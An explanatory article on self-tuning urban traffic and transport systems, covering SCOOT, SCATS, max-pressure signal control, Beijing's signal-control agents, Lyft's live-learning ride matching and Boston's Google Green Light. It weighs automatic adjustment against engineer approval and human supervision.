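# Urban transport systems that tune themselves: gains, human oversight and monitoring

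## What it means for transport infrastructure to tune itself

A self-tuning transport system changes its own settings or decision rules from data, without a person approving each change. Adaptive traffic signals are the most common kind. Similar software sets variable speed limits, meters the traffic joining a motorway and matches vehicles to passengers in dispatch centres. Researchers ran signals that retimed themselves on the streets of Glasgow in the 1970s, and much of London has used such signals for more than thirty years. The newer idea is that the software could also rewrite the rule it uses to retime the signals, and the dispute over how much freedom such systems should have is mostly about this.

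### One junction

An adaptive traffic signal mostly adjusts three numbers, which engineers call the cycle, the split and the offset. The cycle is the time the lights take to complete one full round. For example, a main road might get 50 seconds of green and a side road 30, with about 10 seconds for ambers and for letting the junction clear, which makes a cycle of 90 seconds. The split is the share of green each movement gets, here five-eighths for the main road and three-eighths for the side road. The offset is the delay between the start of green at neighbouring signals. If a second set of lights is 300 metres further along and traffic takes half a minute to get there, its green should start about 30 seconds after the first.

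Other numbers are fixed. In Britain the amber lasts three seconds and the red-and-amber two, whatever the traffic, according to the government's Traffic Advisory Leaflet *General Principles of Traffic Control by Light Signals Part 2 of 4* (2006). Only the length of the green depends on the method of control.

The junction needs a detector to respond to traffic, meaning any sensor that shows what traffic is present. The usual detector is an inductive loop, a coil of wire under the road surface that senses the metal of a vehicle above it. The policy is the rule that determines what the system does based on what it observes. A very simple policy, which British engineers call vehicle actuation, keeps the light green while vehicles keep arriving, up to a set maximum time.

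The objective is the quantity the system's builders want it to improve, very often total vehicle delay. That measures only efficiency, and only for vehicles, while the official purpose of signals is broader. Part 1 of the same Traffic Advisory Leaflet (2006) describes that purpose as separating conflicting traffic in a "safe, efficient and equitable manner", and its definition of traffic includes pedestrians, cyclists and horse riders.

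### Measure, analyse, plan, act

Traffic signals can run well without detectors. When computers first coordinated groups of junctions in the 1960s, they ran timing plans that engineers had worked out from old traffic counts, switching plans by time of day and day of the week. PIARC's *Urban Traffic Control*, a guide from the world road association, calls this open-loop control because the computer receives no data on current traffic. A closed-loop system uses detector readings to choose the timings.

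A closed loop has four steps. At the crossroads, the detectors count cars (measure), and the software estimates how long the queues are (analyse), compares a few possible timings (plan), and sends the chosen one to the lights (act). The detectors then measure the result, and the loop repeats.

This four-step description comes from computing. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) calls the same steps monitor, analyse, plan and execute, and arranges them around a shared store of knowledge. Kephart and Chess worked at IBM, which was worried that large computer systems were becoming too complicated for even skilled staff to install and tune. A big database might have hundreds of adjustable parameters and few people who understood them. The proposed solution was "autonomic" computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and temperature without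 conscious attention. It had four parts: self-configuration, self-optimisation, self-healing and self-protection. An autonomic system would "monitor, experiment with, and tune" its own parameters. Huebscher and McCann, in a survey of the field, date IBM's first use of the term to 2001.

Transport had self-tuning systems long before it adopted the label. Kephart and Chess described how such systems would develop more clearly than most traffic engineers have. They expected software first to gather information for human administrators, then to advise them, and then to make and carry out low-level decisions itself, leaving people with fewer, higher-level decisions. People would set the goals throughout. Kephart and Chess warned that a self-managing system would reduce human error in general but greatly magnify any mistake people made in specifying what they wanted.

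### SCOOT, step by step

SCOOT (Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique) is the best-documented self-tuning signal system. Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory began the research in 1973, soon brought in three signal companies, and tested the system in Glasgow and Coventry. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues explained how it works in *SCOOT* (1981).

The detectors sit far upstream, ideally just past the previous junction, so they register each vehicle well before it reaches the stop line. SCOOT uses the readings to build a "cyclic flow profile" for each street, a histogram of how traffic arrives over one cycle of the upstream lights. Two streets with the same number of cars per hour can have quite different profiles. A well-chosen offset can get nearly all the cars through on green if they arrive in a dense platoon, but coordination does little good if they arrive evenly. SCOOT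 blends new readings into the stored profile, so one unusual cycle does not distort it.

Next comes the prediction. SCOOT has a figure for how long a car takes to cruise from the detector to the stop line, and it controls the lights, so it can keep a running account of the queue. For each short interval:

queue next = max(0, queue now + arrivals − departures)

In the model, no cars leave on red, and on green they leave at a preset saturation rate, the rate at which a standing queue drains across the stop line. The predicted queue is only an estimate, since some cars park or turn off before they arrive and real queues may drain faster or slower than the preset rate. Hunt and colleagues therefore added cross-checks. For example, if stationary cars keep covering a detector that the predicted queue doesn't reach, the model is probably underestimating the queue.

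SCOOT adjusts signal timings to keep its performance index, the sum of the average predicted queues across the area, as low as possible. The index would be zero if every driver met only green lights. Engineers can add a weighted count of stops to it. They can also add the share of time that standing traffic covers the detectors, so that congestion affects the timings more as it gets worse.

Three separate routines then adjust the lights. The timings and step sizes below come from the Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999). A "stage" is a set of traffic movements that get a green light at the same time, and "saturation" is the flow on an approach as a share of the maximum that could get through.

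| Optimiser | How often it acts | Size of step | What it aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Before every change of stage | 1 to 4 seconds | Lowest possible saturation on the junction's worst approach |
| Offset | Once per cycle at each junction | 4 seconds | Lowest performance index on the adjoining streets |
| Cycle | Every 5 minutes for a whole region, or every 2½ when cycle times are rising fast | 4, 8 or 16 seconds | Busiest junction at about 90 per cent saturation |

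For each change of the lights, the split optimiser chooses whether to make it a little early, on schedule or a little late. About two-thirds of its decisions keep to the schedule. When it shifts a change, most of the shift applies only to that cycle and a smaller part is added to the stored timing, so the split follows trends without overreacting to every random bunch of cars. Hunt and colleagues estimated that 50 junctions with three stages each and a 90-second cycle would require about 6,000 such decisions an hour.

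The offset optimiser makes the same kind of comparison for a junction and the streets that link it to its neighbours. These small areas overlap, so a change at one junction alters the calculation for the next. Hunt and colleagues found that each small area settled close to its own best value. They thought the whole network probably did too, but could not establish this.

A longer cycle leaves a larger share of its time for moving traffic, because each change of stage wastes roughly the same few seconds however long the cycle is. If 10 seconds are lost per cycle, traffic can move for 75 per cent of a 40-second cycle and 92 per cent of a 120-second one. SCOOT therefore lengthens the cycle when the busiest junction goes above 90 per cent saturation and shortens it when there is spare capacity. Long cycles also mean long reds for pedestrians and drivers, so engineers set an upper bound, typically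 90 to 120 seconds. A lower bound of around 30 or 40 seconds protects pedestrian crossing times and minimum greens.

Earlier responsive systems replaced one whole plan with another, and each switch held up traffic for a cycle or more. A new plan had to run for at least ten minutes to make up for the disruption, which meant forecasting traffic ten minutes ahead, and nobody could do that well. According to the 1999 leaflet, those systems did worse than changing plans at set times of day. Adjusting a plan in small steps avoids both the disruption and the need for that forecast, and a faulty detector does less damage before the software detects the fault.

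Small steps still add up. An offset that moves 4 seconds per cycle in the same direction has moved 40 seconds after ten cycles, which takes 15 minutes on a 90-second cycle. By mid-morning the lights may be running a plan that no engineer designed. Engineers still control the minimum green times, the limits on cycle length, and a setting from 0 to 5 that determines which optimisers may act at a given junction. Hunt and colleagues recommended switching the optimisers on gradually, starting with the queue model alone while the lights stay on a fixed plan.

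### SCATS and the library of plans

The New South Wales road authority developed the other widespread system, SCATS (Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System), in the late 1970s. It now runs more than 63,000 intersections in 33 countries. SCATS is easier to install than SCOOT because it needs detectors only at the stop line, where most existing signals already have them. It divides a network into groups of one to ten intersections and runs each group separately until traffic conditions justify joining them.

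SCOOT is usually described as calculating its timings as it runs, while SCATS uses detected traffic to select from a library of plans that engineers prepared beforehand. Sources classify SCATS inconsistently, however. A 1993 review by Wood, reproduced by the University of Leeds, lists it under "plan generation", while PIARC describes it as optimising cycle, split and offset in response to measured volumes. The inconsistency arises partly because SCATS has two layers. A regional computer sets the targets for a group of junctions, and the roadside controller can still extend a green, end it early or skip a stage that nobody is waiting for.

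For oversight, whether a system chooses from a library of plans matters more than what the system is called. An engineer can check every plan in a library before any of them is used. Nobody can check a plan in advance if it is built in four-second steps, so the best available substitute is to check the rule that produces the steps and the limits around it. This works as long as the rule stays the same.

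### Four depths of self-adjustment

"Self-tuning" has several meanings, and people who disagree about it often have different ones in mind. Sorting them by what the software is allowed to change helps avoid this confusion.

At depth one, a system changes its output by following a fixed rule. Vehicle actuation is an example, and so is SCOOT on an ordinary day, when it constantly adjusts the timing of green lights using the method its engineers installed. Cities have used systems like this since about 1980.

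At depth two the software also changes the parameters of its rule. Modest forms of this are also in service. Version 3.1 of SCOOT, from 1996, made the permitted step sizes flexible, so that the optimisers can make bigger changes when cycles are long or after an incident. Ramp meters in the SCATS family, which control traffic joining a motorway, can recalibrate the detector reading they use to identify the onset of congestion. The line between depths one and two is blurry, because a rule whose step sizes are set by a fixed formula could be called a single, more complicated fixed rule. A practical test is whether the settings sheet from the day of installation still gives the value in use today.

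Many parameter changes in these systems are not self-tuning, because a person chooses the values. SCOOT, for example, lets a traffic manager set how much weight to give particular streets, such as those many buses use, and hold back traffic at the edge of a sensitive area once saturation there passes a chosen threshold.

At depth three, the system relearns the policy itself, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. A frozen policy is learned beforehand, normally in a traffic simulator, and does not change once it is in service. With live learning, the policy keeps changing on the street in response to the results of its own actions. Frozen policies have been used at some real junctions, but live learning on public roads is still largely a proposal.

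At depth four the software would change the objective. A system built to reduce vehicle delay might, based on its own data, begin to give bus passengers' time double weight, or to trade delay against exhaust fumes. SCOOT and SCATS don't do this, and depth four is still only theoretical. In practice, people change the objectives. Intertraffic, a trade publication, describes FUSION, London's replacement for SCOOT, as moving from minimising vehicle delay and stops to serving the needs of all road users. The transport authority and its supplier made that choice, and Kephart and Chess would also have left it to them.

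### What learning adds

Traffic signals have adjusted themselves for over forty years. Machine learning mainly removes the engineer's model. In SCOOT, people wrote the queue model and set the cruise times and the 90 per cent target. Where one of these is wrong for a street, SCOOT repeats the mistake until somebody recalibrates it, and the 1999 leaflet calls that calibration critical to the system's performance. A learning system can in principle correct such an error from results. It can also use information that SCOOT's model cannot, such as a cyclist's path tracked by camera, and find tactics that nobody would have thought to write as a rule.

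Live learning takes away repeatability. If an engineer gives basic SCOOT Monday's detector data again on Friday, with the same settings and starting timings, it will produce the same steps. The engineer can therefore replay a bad morning and find the step that caused the problem. A frozen policy is also repeatable, though its reasoning is much harder to read. With live learning, the Friday run may differ because four days of results have altered the policy, so a test passed on Monday is evidence only about an earlier version.

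This is harder when neighbouring junctions learn separately, because each is adapting to others that are also changing. Kephart and Chess raised the problem for computer systems in 2003, when theory offered no guarantee that such a group would become stable and experiments had already found instabilities. SCOOT's overlapping areas have the same problem, but its four-second steps keep it mild.

### Approval, supervision and absence

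The term "human in the loop" covers two different roles, approval and supervision, and a person who does neither is not in the loop. Approval means consenting to a change before it takes effect. Supervision means watching the running system with the power to step in.

A program such as TRANSYT, SCOOT's older offline relative, calculates fixed-time plans, which take effect only when someone approves them and transfers them to the control computer. SCOOT removed that step because it makes 6,000 decisions an hour for 50 junctions, or one every 0.6 seconds, and a person could not approve each one at that rate.

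Large cities supervise the systems that tune their traffic signals. *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management*, from Transport for London (TfL), describes a control centre that is staffed round the clock and intervenes when an accident or event disrupts the roads. Smaller places may have less supervision. The 1999 Traffic Advisory Leaflet advertised SCOOT, an adaptive signal control system, as not needing an operator's full-time attention, and noted that it could report its own faults to a maintenance contractor while the control room was empty. A town's signals can therefore run overnight with nobody watching them, and this has been ordinary for decades.

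One system can combine all of these at different depths. In London, nobody approves a four-second step, but staff watch the whole network, engineers review 1,300 signals a year to check that they work efficiently, and a new optimiser is bought through a public contract. The current disagreement is about the layers between the step and the optimiser, which are the parameters and, above all, the policy. Supporters of dropping approval for these layers can cite Beijing's signal agents, while supporters of keeping it can cite Tokyo's plan.

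### Late 2026

London shows how slowly the equipment is replaced. In June 2024 TfL (2024) announced that it had moved, over two weeks, almost 4,000 junctions, 1,500 pedestrian crossings and more than 16,000 detectors to a new cloud-based system, the Real Time Optimiser. The system's supplier, Yunex Traffic (2024), put the total at 5,500 signal sites. Some accounts give a larger figure. For example, CiTTi Magazine's *How is artificial intelligence and data helping cities cut congestion, curb emissions* (2025) reports that all of London's roughly 6,400 signals moved, but TfL's release gives 6,400 as the number of signals it manages.

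The name "Real Time Optimiser" also suggests a bigger change than the one made in 2024. The official notice of the £19 million contract on Contracts Finder (2018) described it as a replacement for SCOOT, but London got a new platform, with SCOOT still adjusting the lights. According to TfL's *London on the move* (January 2026), the existing system optimises 4,300 signals. FUSION, the new adaptive optimiser, was then due at 500 sites by the end of the 2025/26 financial year and at 4,350 by the end of 2030/31. TfL calls FUSION AI-driven, but the published descriptions suggest better modelling and forecasting, more data and a broader objective, all of which can fit within depth one.

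Dubai is at an earlier stage but has a shorter timetable. In November 2026 Ahmed Bahrozyan, a senior official at the emirate's Roads and Transport Authority, said on local radio that every traffic signal in Dubai would be connected to the authority's control centre early the following year. Software would then use cameras and existing systems to anticipate congestion and adjust signal timings dynamically. *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that he expects congestion to fall by at least 10 per cent. He added that other projects would also help to ease traffic, so it will be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the signals. His description could apply equally well to a system that applies a fixed rule to good traffic forecasts or to one whose control policy keeps learning while in use.

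## The case for letting the system change itself without approval

London's engineers review each of the city's traffic signals roughly once every five years on average, but traffic on a street can change in five minutes. People who want self-tuning systems to act without approval argue that nobody can retime signals fast enough to keep up, that no plan written beforehand can foresee how traffic will change, and that a useful adjustment loses much of its value while it waits for approval.

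*Adaptive Cities* (Gershenson, Santi and Ratti, 2016) argues that an urban system works better if it can adapt as quickly as its conditions change. Optimisation means finding the best settings for a known problem, but a city's problems change too quickly for that. Drivers respond to the lights and to each other, so retiming a junction also changes the traffic that the new timings were meant for.

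Supporters of self-tuning also rely on Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics, the study of control. It states that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are situations that call for different responses. If five crossroads have four approaches each, and every approach is either busy or quiet, there are 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. No traffic office can prepare a million plans, but a short rule can produce a response to every combination, including ones that have never occurred, although the quality of the response depends on the rule.

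Changes that wait for an engineer can come too late to help much. If the traffic from a football match lasts 20 minutes, and an engineer takes 15 minutes to notice it, work out new timings and get them approved, the new timings help for only five minutes and may do harm after that.

### Lights that organise themselves

Gershenson (2018), in *Self-organizing urban transportation systems*, describes traffic lights that need no central computer and no timing plan. Each junction follows six instructions:

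1. At every tick of the clock, count the vehicles near the red light, whether moving or waiting, and add them to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, switch the lights and start again from zero.
2. Keep each green for at least a set minimum time.
3. Hold the green if the last few cars in a group are about to cross.
4. Switch if nobody is coming towards the green and somebody is coming towards the red.
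5. Switch if a car has stopped just beyond the green light, because the road ahead is full.
6. If cars have stopped just beyond the junction in both directions, turn both lights red until one direction clears.

Most of the system's behaviour comes from the first instruction. Suppose the threshold is 40 and the clock ticks once a second. A car waiting alone gets a green after 41 seconds, while eight cars waiting together get one after six, as long as the other street has had its minimum green time. The lone car waits longer so that others can join it. They then leave as a platoon, and a large enough platoon can trigger the green at the next junction before it arrives, which coordinates the junctions without anybody setting an offset.

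Gershenson compared these lights with a fixed "green wave" on a simulated grid of ten streets by ten. In light traffic, the green wave let cars move freely in two directions, but cars going in the other two had to stop every three blocks. With the self-organising lights, no car stopped. In medium traffic, there was always a car crossing each junction, and in heavy traffic the last two instructions prevented gridlock unless the simulation began with junctions already blocked. In an earlier simulation that he cites, waiting times fell by half on average.

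These gains are large, but they were measured against a green wave on a fixed timetable, which is much easier to beat than SCOOT. The simulation also left out pedestrians, and Gershenson acknowledged that they still had to be included.

### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control is a second local rule, and it comes with a mathematical proof. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Tassiulas and Ephremides, who devised it in 1992 for routing data packets through radio networks. Pravin Varaiya, an engineer at Berkeley, published the classic version for traffic signals in 2013.

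The idea is to give green to the traffic that has the most cars waiting and the most room to go. For each movement through the junction, the controller takes the number of cars waiting and subtracts the queue they would join on the next street. It multiplies the difference by the movement's saturation rate. Adding up the results for all the movements that share a green gives the pressure of that phase (what British engineers call a stage):

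P = Σ c(l,m) × [ x(l,m) − Σ r(m,p) × x(m,p) ]

Here x(l,m) is the queue on street l waiting to enter street m, and c(l,m) is its saturation rate. The inner sum is the average queue ahead, where r(m,p) is the share of cars on street m that go on to street p, and x(m,p) is the queue waiting to do so. The phase with the highest pressure gets the green until the next decision.

Suppose phase A has 12 cars waiting. On the street beyond, half the traffic goes straight on, joining a queue of 6 cars, and half turns, joining a queue of 2, so the average queue ahead is 4. Phase B has 9 cars waiting and an empty street beyond. Both phases discharge 0.5 cars a second.

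- Phase A: 0.5 × (12 − 4) = 4
- Phase B: 0.5 × (9 − 0) = 4.5

B gets the green despite its shorter queue, because letting A's cars through would partly just move them from one queue to another. Ten seconds of green lets five of B's cars through. If no others have arrived and those five are now queuing on the next street, B's pressure falls to 0.5 × (4 − 5) = −0.5, and A gets the next green.

Varaiya proved that max-pressure keeps the average total queue bounded for every feasible demand. A demand is feasible if some division of green time gives every movement more capacity than it needs. For example, a movement that discharges 0.5 cars a second during green and has green 40 per cent of the time can handle 12 cars a minute, so its demand must be below 12. If demand exceeds what the network can carry, no method of control can stop the queues from growing.

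The proof gives the network a score, the sum of the squares of all its queues. Squaring makes long queues count heavily. In the example, moving one car from A's queue of 12 to a queue of 4 changes the score from 144 + 16 to 121 + 25, a fall of 14. Moving one of B's cars changes it from 81 + 0 to 64 + 1, a fall of 16. Choosing the highest pressure is therefore roughly the same as choosing the quickest expected fall in the score. For any feasible demand, the proof then shows that

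expected change in score ≤ k − ε × (size of the queues)

where k and ε are positive constants. Once the queues grow larger than k/ε, the score tends to fall, so over the long run their average size cannot exceed k/ε.

This also explains why the controller doesn't need a demand forecast. To divide up the green time in a fixed plan, an engineer has to know how much traffic each street will carry. If the demand is feasible, a suitable division exists even if nobody knows it, and at each decision max-pressure keeps the score's expected growth at least as low as that division would. The controller can use queue lengths instead of a forecast because queues grow where a street has had too little green time. It still needs the saturation rates and the share of traffic making each turn.

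The proof depends on assumptions that real streets break. Al Asif and colleagues list four:

| Assumption | What happens on a street |
|---|---|
| A car leaving one queue joins the next immediately | It takes time to drive there |
| A queue takes up no space, so the next street always has room | Short streets fill up and block the junction behind |
| Every turning movement has its own queue | Cars going different ways often share a lane |
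| The share of cars making each turn is fixed | Drivers change route to avoid congestion |

Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that queues stay bounded, and a queue that stays at 400 cars forever is bounded. The basic rule also sets no limit on how long one car can wait. A single car on a side street with an empty road ahead has a pressure of 0.5, while a main road that always has three cars waiting to enter an empty street has a pressure of 1.5 and keeps the green light. In discussions about using max-pressure in practice, critics objected to the lack of a regular cycle, and Levin (2020) responded with a version that has a cycle and keeps the stability property.

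Kouvelas, Lioris and colleagues (2014), in *Maximum pressure controller for stabilizing queues in signalized arterial networks*, tested more practical versions of the controller in simulation. One version gives each phase a minimum green time long enough for pedestrians to cross, then divides the remaining time in proportion to pressure. If 34 seconds remain in the cycle, phase A in the example gets 16 and phase B gets 18. Kouvelas and colleagues also stress cost. Fewer than 10 per cent of American junctions used adaptive signals at the time, partly because central systems need so much detection and communication equipment. A max-pressure controller uses only measurements from its own junction and the adjoining streets.

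Max-pressure has had few trials on real streets. Al Asif and colleagues describe one at a junction in Jerusalem, one at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, and one at a junction in Nesher, Israel. All three reported some improvement, but they kept the existing order of phases, so none tested the free choice of phase that Varaiya's original rule allows.

There is also some evidence against leaving every junction to its own rule. The same review describes a simulation of a real network with 33 junctions. Using max-pressure at all of them cut total travel time by 8.2 per cent, while using it at only eight well-chosen junctions cut it by 10.4 per cent. Choosing those eight required a person or another program to look at the whole network.

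### From a fixed rule to a changing one

Gershenson's six instructions and the max-pressure formula are depth-one systems because they don't change while the lights run. They support the claim that nobody needs to approve each green light, which cities using SCOOT accepted decades ago, but they don't show that software should be free to change its own rule.

The argument for that next step is that rules also go out of date. Gershenson found an example in metro lines, where trains tend to bunch because a late train has more passengers to pick up, which makes it later, while the train behind has fewer and catches up. He and a colleague simulated a line with five stations and eight trains and tried different limits on how long trains could wait at stations. No single limit worked best for every level of crowding, so they let the system set the limit according to the number of passengers. Except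 at the heaviest passenger flows, delays were about six times as long with no limit as with the self-adjusting one.

In that simulation, the system changed one parameter, using a formula that the researchers had chosen. Reinforcement learning can change the whole policy, in which case the max-pressure proof no longer applies. Several research groups have trained signal controllers using pressure as the reward. Al Asif and colleagues point out that these controllers lack the stability guarantee, because nothing forces them to choose the phase with the highest pressure. Other researchers keep the max-pressure rule and use learning to adjust parts of it. In a 2026 example, a program learns how to combine several measures of pressure, and the stability proof still holds. So a system can in principle change itself and keep a guarantee, as long as it changes only the parts that the proof allows.

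### Five agents in Chaoyang

Beijing's Chaoyang district has gone far in letting its traffic-signal system change itself without approval. Between June and August 2026 it introduced "signal-control agents" at 62 junctions, mostly along Chaoyang Road and in the Wangjing area, under the guidance of the city's traffic police. Beijing Daily's *AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes five programs, supplied by Qianfang Technology, that handle coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation in a closed loop.

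The diagnosis agent scans the whole area day and night for more than 30 kinds of traffic event, such as a jam or a queue spilling back into the junction behind, and analyses the cause. The optimisation agent generates and refines a new timing plan, which the control agent sends to the lights. Judging by their names, the evaluation agent checks the result and the coordination agent keeps the other four working together. Software therefore carries out every step of the measure, analyse, plan and act loop of autonomic computing.

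The system uses data from navigation apps, roadside video and the road network. For example, it can count the cars still waiting at a junction when the green light ends, then adjust the lights on either side so that the junction upstream releases traffic in batches instead of sending it all into a full street.

Police officers used to do much of this work, watching known bottlenecks in the morning and evening peaks and changing the lights by hand when necessary, while staff checked reports one junction at a time. The software now completes an inspection round every 15 to 20 minutes. Beijing News' *AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), a comment piece, argues that officers can now spend more time on accidents, emergencies and protecting children on their way to school. According to published monitoring figures, delay at the main junctions has fallen by at least 15 per cent on average.

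Beijing Daily's account doesn't include a step where an officer approves a timing plan before it reaches the lights, and it doesn't suggest that the agents rewrite their own methods. Chaoyang has therefore taken the choice of timing plan away from people, but it isn't known to use live learning.

In Beijing's Haidian district, traffic-signal software produces options faster than a person could read them, let alone compare them, which makes approval look impractical. According to People's Daily Online's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026), the system runs at 19 junctions and can generate about 200 sets of timings within 50 seconds. It also automatically lengthens a green light by up to 15 seconds when a junction is crowded.

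Yet Beijing's police also use a system that advises them. ITHome's *高德发布“云控红绿灯”系统* reports that the navigation company Amap gives them real-time suggestions for signal timing at nearly 100 junctions, some also in Chaoyang. Advice and automatic control are both workable at this scale, so supporters of automatic control need to show that it does better.

### Live learning at Lyft

Five years before the Chaoyang project, the American ride-hailing company Lyft let an important system, its ride-matching algorithm, keep learning while in use. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at Lyft, describe it in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* as the first documented ride-matching algorithm to learn in real time.

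Lyft matches riders and drivers in batches every few seconds, because the nearest driver is often the wrong choice. Suppose driver A is three minutes from the first rider and ten from the second, while driver B is two minutes from the first and five from the second. Sending B, the nearest driver, to the first rider leaves A with the second, for a total of 12 minutes of driving. Sending A to the first rider and B to the second takes eight. Lyft's software gives every possible pairing a weight and picks the set of pairings with the highest total.

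The new system learned those weights. It kept an estimate, V, of how much an available driver at a given place and time could expect to earn from then on. After each trip it compared the estimate with what had happened:

V(start) ← V(start) + α × [ fare + γᵈ × V(destination) − V(start) ]

The learning rate α determines how far one trip moves the estimate, and γᵈ slightly discounts the value of the destination because the driver takes time d to get there. Suppose the estimates are $100 at the start and $75 at the destination, and the fare is $45. If we ignore the discount, the trip was worth $20 more than expected, and with α at 0.1 the estimate for the starting point rises to $102. A driver who sits idle earns nothing, so the estimate for that location gradually falls.

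The system also uses the expression in square brackets, adjusted for the chance of a cancellation, as the weight of a match. The $45 trip has a weight of 20, while a $30 trip to an area where the estimate is $100 has a weight of 30. The system prefers the $30 trip because it leaves the driver in a better place. Each match changes the estimates, which then affect the next match, and no one approves either change. Earlier systems of this kind learned from stored data and then stayed fixed for as long as a week.

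Demand for Lyft rides collapsed when the pandemic began in early 2020, then recovered unevenly from place to place, with further shocks from new variants and petrol prices. The company therefore wanted a matching system that could adapt by itself. Azagirre and colleagues show the system doing so in Miami. Around New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, its estimates rose well above the previous week's, then came back into line by the end of the week.

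Lyft couldn't test the new system by giving it to half its riders and comparing them with the rest, because both groups would share the same drivers. Instead, it turned the system on and off for everyone in a region, in alternating blocks of time, and discarded the data around each switch. The effects took two or three hours to settle, so the blocks had to be longer than four hours and the experiment ran for weeks. While the new system was on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 per cent, and rider cancellations fell by 3 per cent. The company estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year and introduced the system in all its regions in 2021.

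This is good evidence that live learning can work in a large transport business, but it doesn't measure the benefit of updating without approval. The experiment compared the new system with matching that ignored a driver's future earnings, not with a version that learned the same estimates and updated them once a week after an engineer had checked them. Some of the 13 per cent, perhaps most of it, could have come from taking future earnings into account.

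People also played a larger part than the word "self-tuning" suggests. An early version did not account for some details of the market and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases. The engineers used a simple formula for the estimates because they considered a neural network too opaque for such an important component. Mistakes also did fairly little harm, since Lyft can switch a driver to a different rider after making a match.

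By 2023 Lyft was extending the method to other parts of its business. But Azagirre and colleagues found that most other uses of live learning were in games, simulations and low-risk applications, and conceded that "it is hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself". Cities have only partly adopted this approach to traffic control. Chaoyang and Haidian have automated the choice of timings, and suppliers now advertise systems that run without people. VivaCity's product page, *AI powered signal control*, promises software that "removes the need for manual intervention". However, VivaCity developed its algorithms in traffic simulations rather than by letting them learn on the road.

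### When the sensors fail

Beijing News supports the Chaoyang project but warns that the system depends heavily on sensors and network links. It says the city needs a thorough plan for people to take over and a quick way to return to conventional control. Otherwise, broken equipment, extreme weather or a network outage could cause chaos across a wide area.

Supporters can accept all of this, because a plan for taking over is a form of supervision that doesn't require a city to approve each change. Tokyo intends to do roughly that. Newspim reporter 오, citing the Nikkei newspaper, writes in *日도쿄, AI 신호등 전면 확대..."정체 줄이고 물류 효율 높인다* that the city's police plan to put about 8,000 signals under AI control from as early as April 2027. The software will adjust the lights by itself in ordinary traffic, but the police will keep the same number of control-room staff to deal with major jams and emergencies.

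Supporters can also argue that a failure does less harm in some designs than in others. A max-pressure controller uses data only from its own junction and the neighbouring streets, so one broken link need not disrupt the rest of the city. This argument is weaker for Chaoyang, where agents coordinate junctions using data from navigation apps and other outside sources.

The reply works best for failures that somebody notices. In the max-pressure example, suppose the detector for phase B sticks at 9 cars while the street beyond stays empty. B's pressure stays at 4.5 even when no cars are waiting, and phase A, with 4 cars queuing on the street beyond it, gets no green until 14 are waiting. The lights keep changing and no alarm sounds. A police officer watching the junction would notice within a few minutes, but in Chaoyang the software has taken over that job.

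Tokyo's police have decided to keep human approval for unforeseen events, although advocates of self-changing systems regard these as the best reason not to wait for people. Under Tokyo's plan, when an accident causes an unusual jam, the software will propose new timings to the control-room staff.

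## The case for an engineer approving each change

Tokyo's staff will be free to reject such a proposal. People who favour approval want an engineer to have the same power over every lasting change to a signal. They are happy for software to find improvements, but they want a named engineer who knows the street and is accountable for the result to decide whether to make them.

Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former Chief of Streets, makes this case in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. He argues that many engineering decisions that look technical are choices about whose time matters, and that a smarter program could not settle them.

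His example is a busy junction near a train station, where software might recommend a longer cycle. Suppose pedestrians can start crossing during 20 seconds of each cycle. Somebody who arrives at a random moment then waits, on average,

(cycle − 20)² / (2 × cycle)

The average pedestrian wait comes to 27 seconds with a 90-second cycle and 42 seconds with a 120-second one. If 1,000 people cross in an hour, the longer cycle adds about four hours to their combined waiting time. Drivers gain, because with 10 seconds lost per cycle, the share of time in which traffic can move rises from 89 to 92 per cent. Whether the drivers' gain justifies the longer waits depends on who uses the street, and the software that Boston uses doesn't account for pedestrians' waiting time.

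### Green Light in Boston

Google's Green Light software helps to retime traffic signals but is not connected to them. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, Google first works out a junction's existing cycle, split and coordination with neighbouring lights from the movements of people using Google Maps. It then models how traffic stops and waits there over the day, and looks for a better timing.

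The recommendation appears on a dashboard, and a city engineer accepts or rejects it. The change is usually small, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another. If the engineer accepts it, they enter the new timing with the city's own tools, which can take as little as five minutes. Two weeks later, Google reports on the effect, and the city then decides whether to keep the change.

Boston has used this procedure since 2024 to change more than a quarter of its 900 signalised junctions. Franklin-Hodge explains that Google sometimes gets the order of the phases wrong at complicated junctions, because it has to deduce the order from vehicle movements. An engineer who knows the junction can spot this. Some of the opportunities Google found came from broken detectors or wrongly configured plans, and an engineer who simply accepted the new timing would have compensated for the fault instead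 of fixing it. Green Light also doesn't analyse whole corridors, so it can recommend a change that moves a queue to a junction with less room for it.

But Boston's engineers also approved many changes that didn't work. The city reversed changes at about a third of the locations, roughly 75 junctions, because they had brought no improvement or had made something worse. Those reversals clearly mattered a great deal. It is harder to tell how much the initial approval step achieved, because Franklin-Hodge doesn't say how many recommendations engineers rejected at that stage.

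### Miovision's workflow

Miovision (2026), a Canadian supplier, sells a system that does connect to the signals. This is the vendor's own account, from a press release of May 2026, and its figures deserve the usual caution. The workflow has five steps:

1. Analyse. An AI assistant called Mateo searches live and past data for junctions that perform badly, and answers engineers' questions about them.
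2. Optimise. The engineers choose an objective, such as less delay or less fuel, and a genetic algorithm looks for the best plan. An algorithm of this kind generates many candidate plans, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats.
3. Review. An engineer compares the new plan with the old one side by side.
4. Deploy. After approval, the system sends the plan to the roadside controller.
5. Validate. The system produces a report on the result and keeps a history of versions.

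An engineer approves each change at the third step, but the choice of objective at the second step probably matters as much. If the engineer asks for less vehicle delay at the station junction, every plan that comes back for review will already favour drivers.

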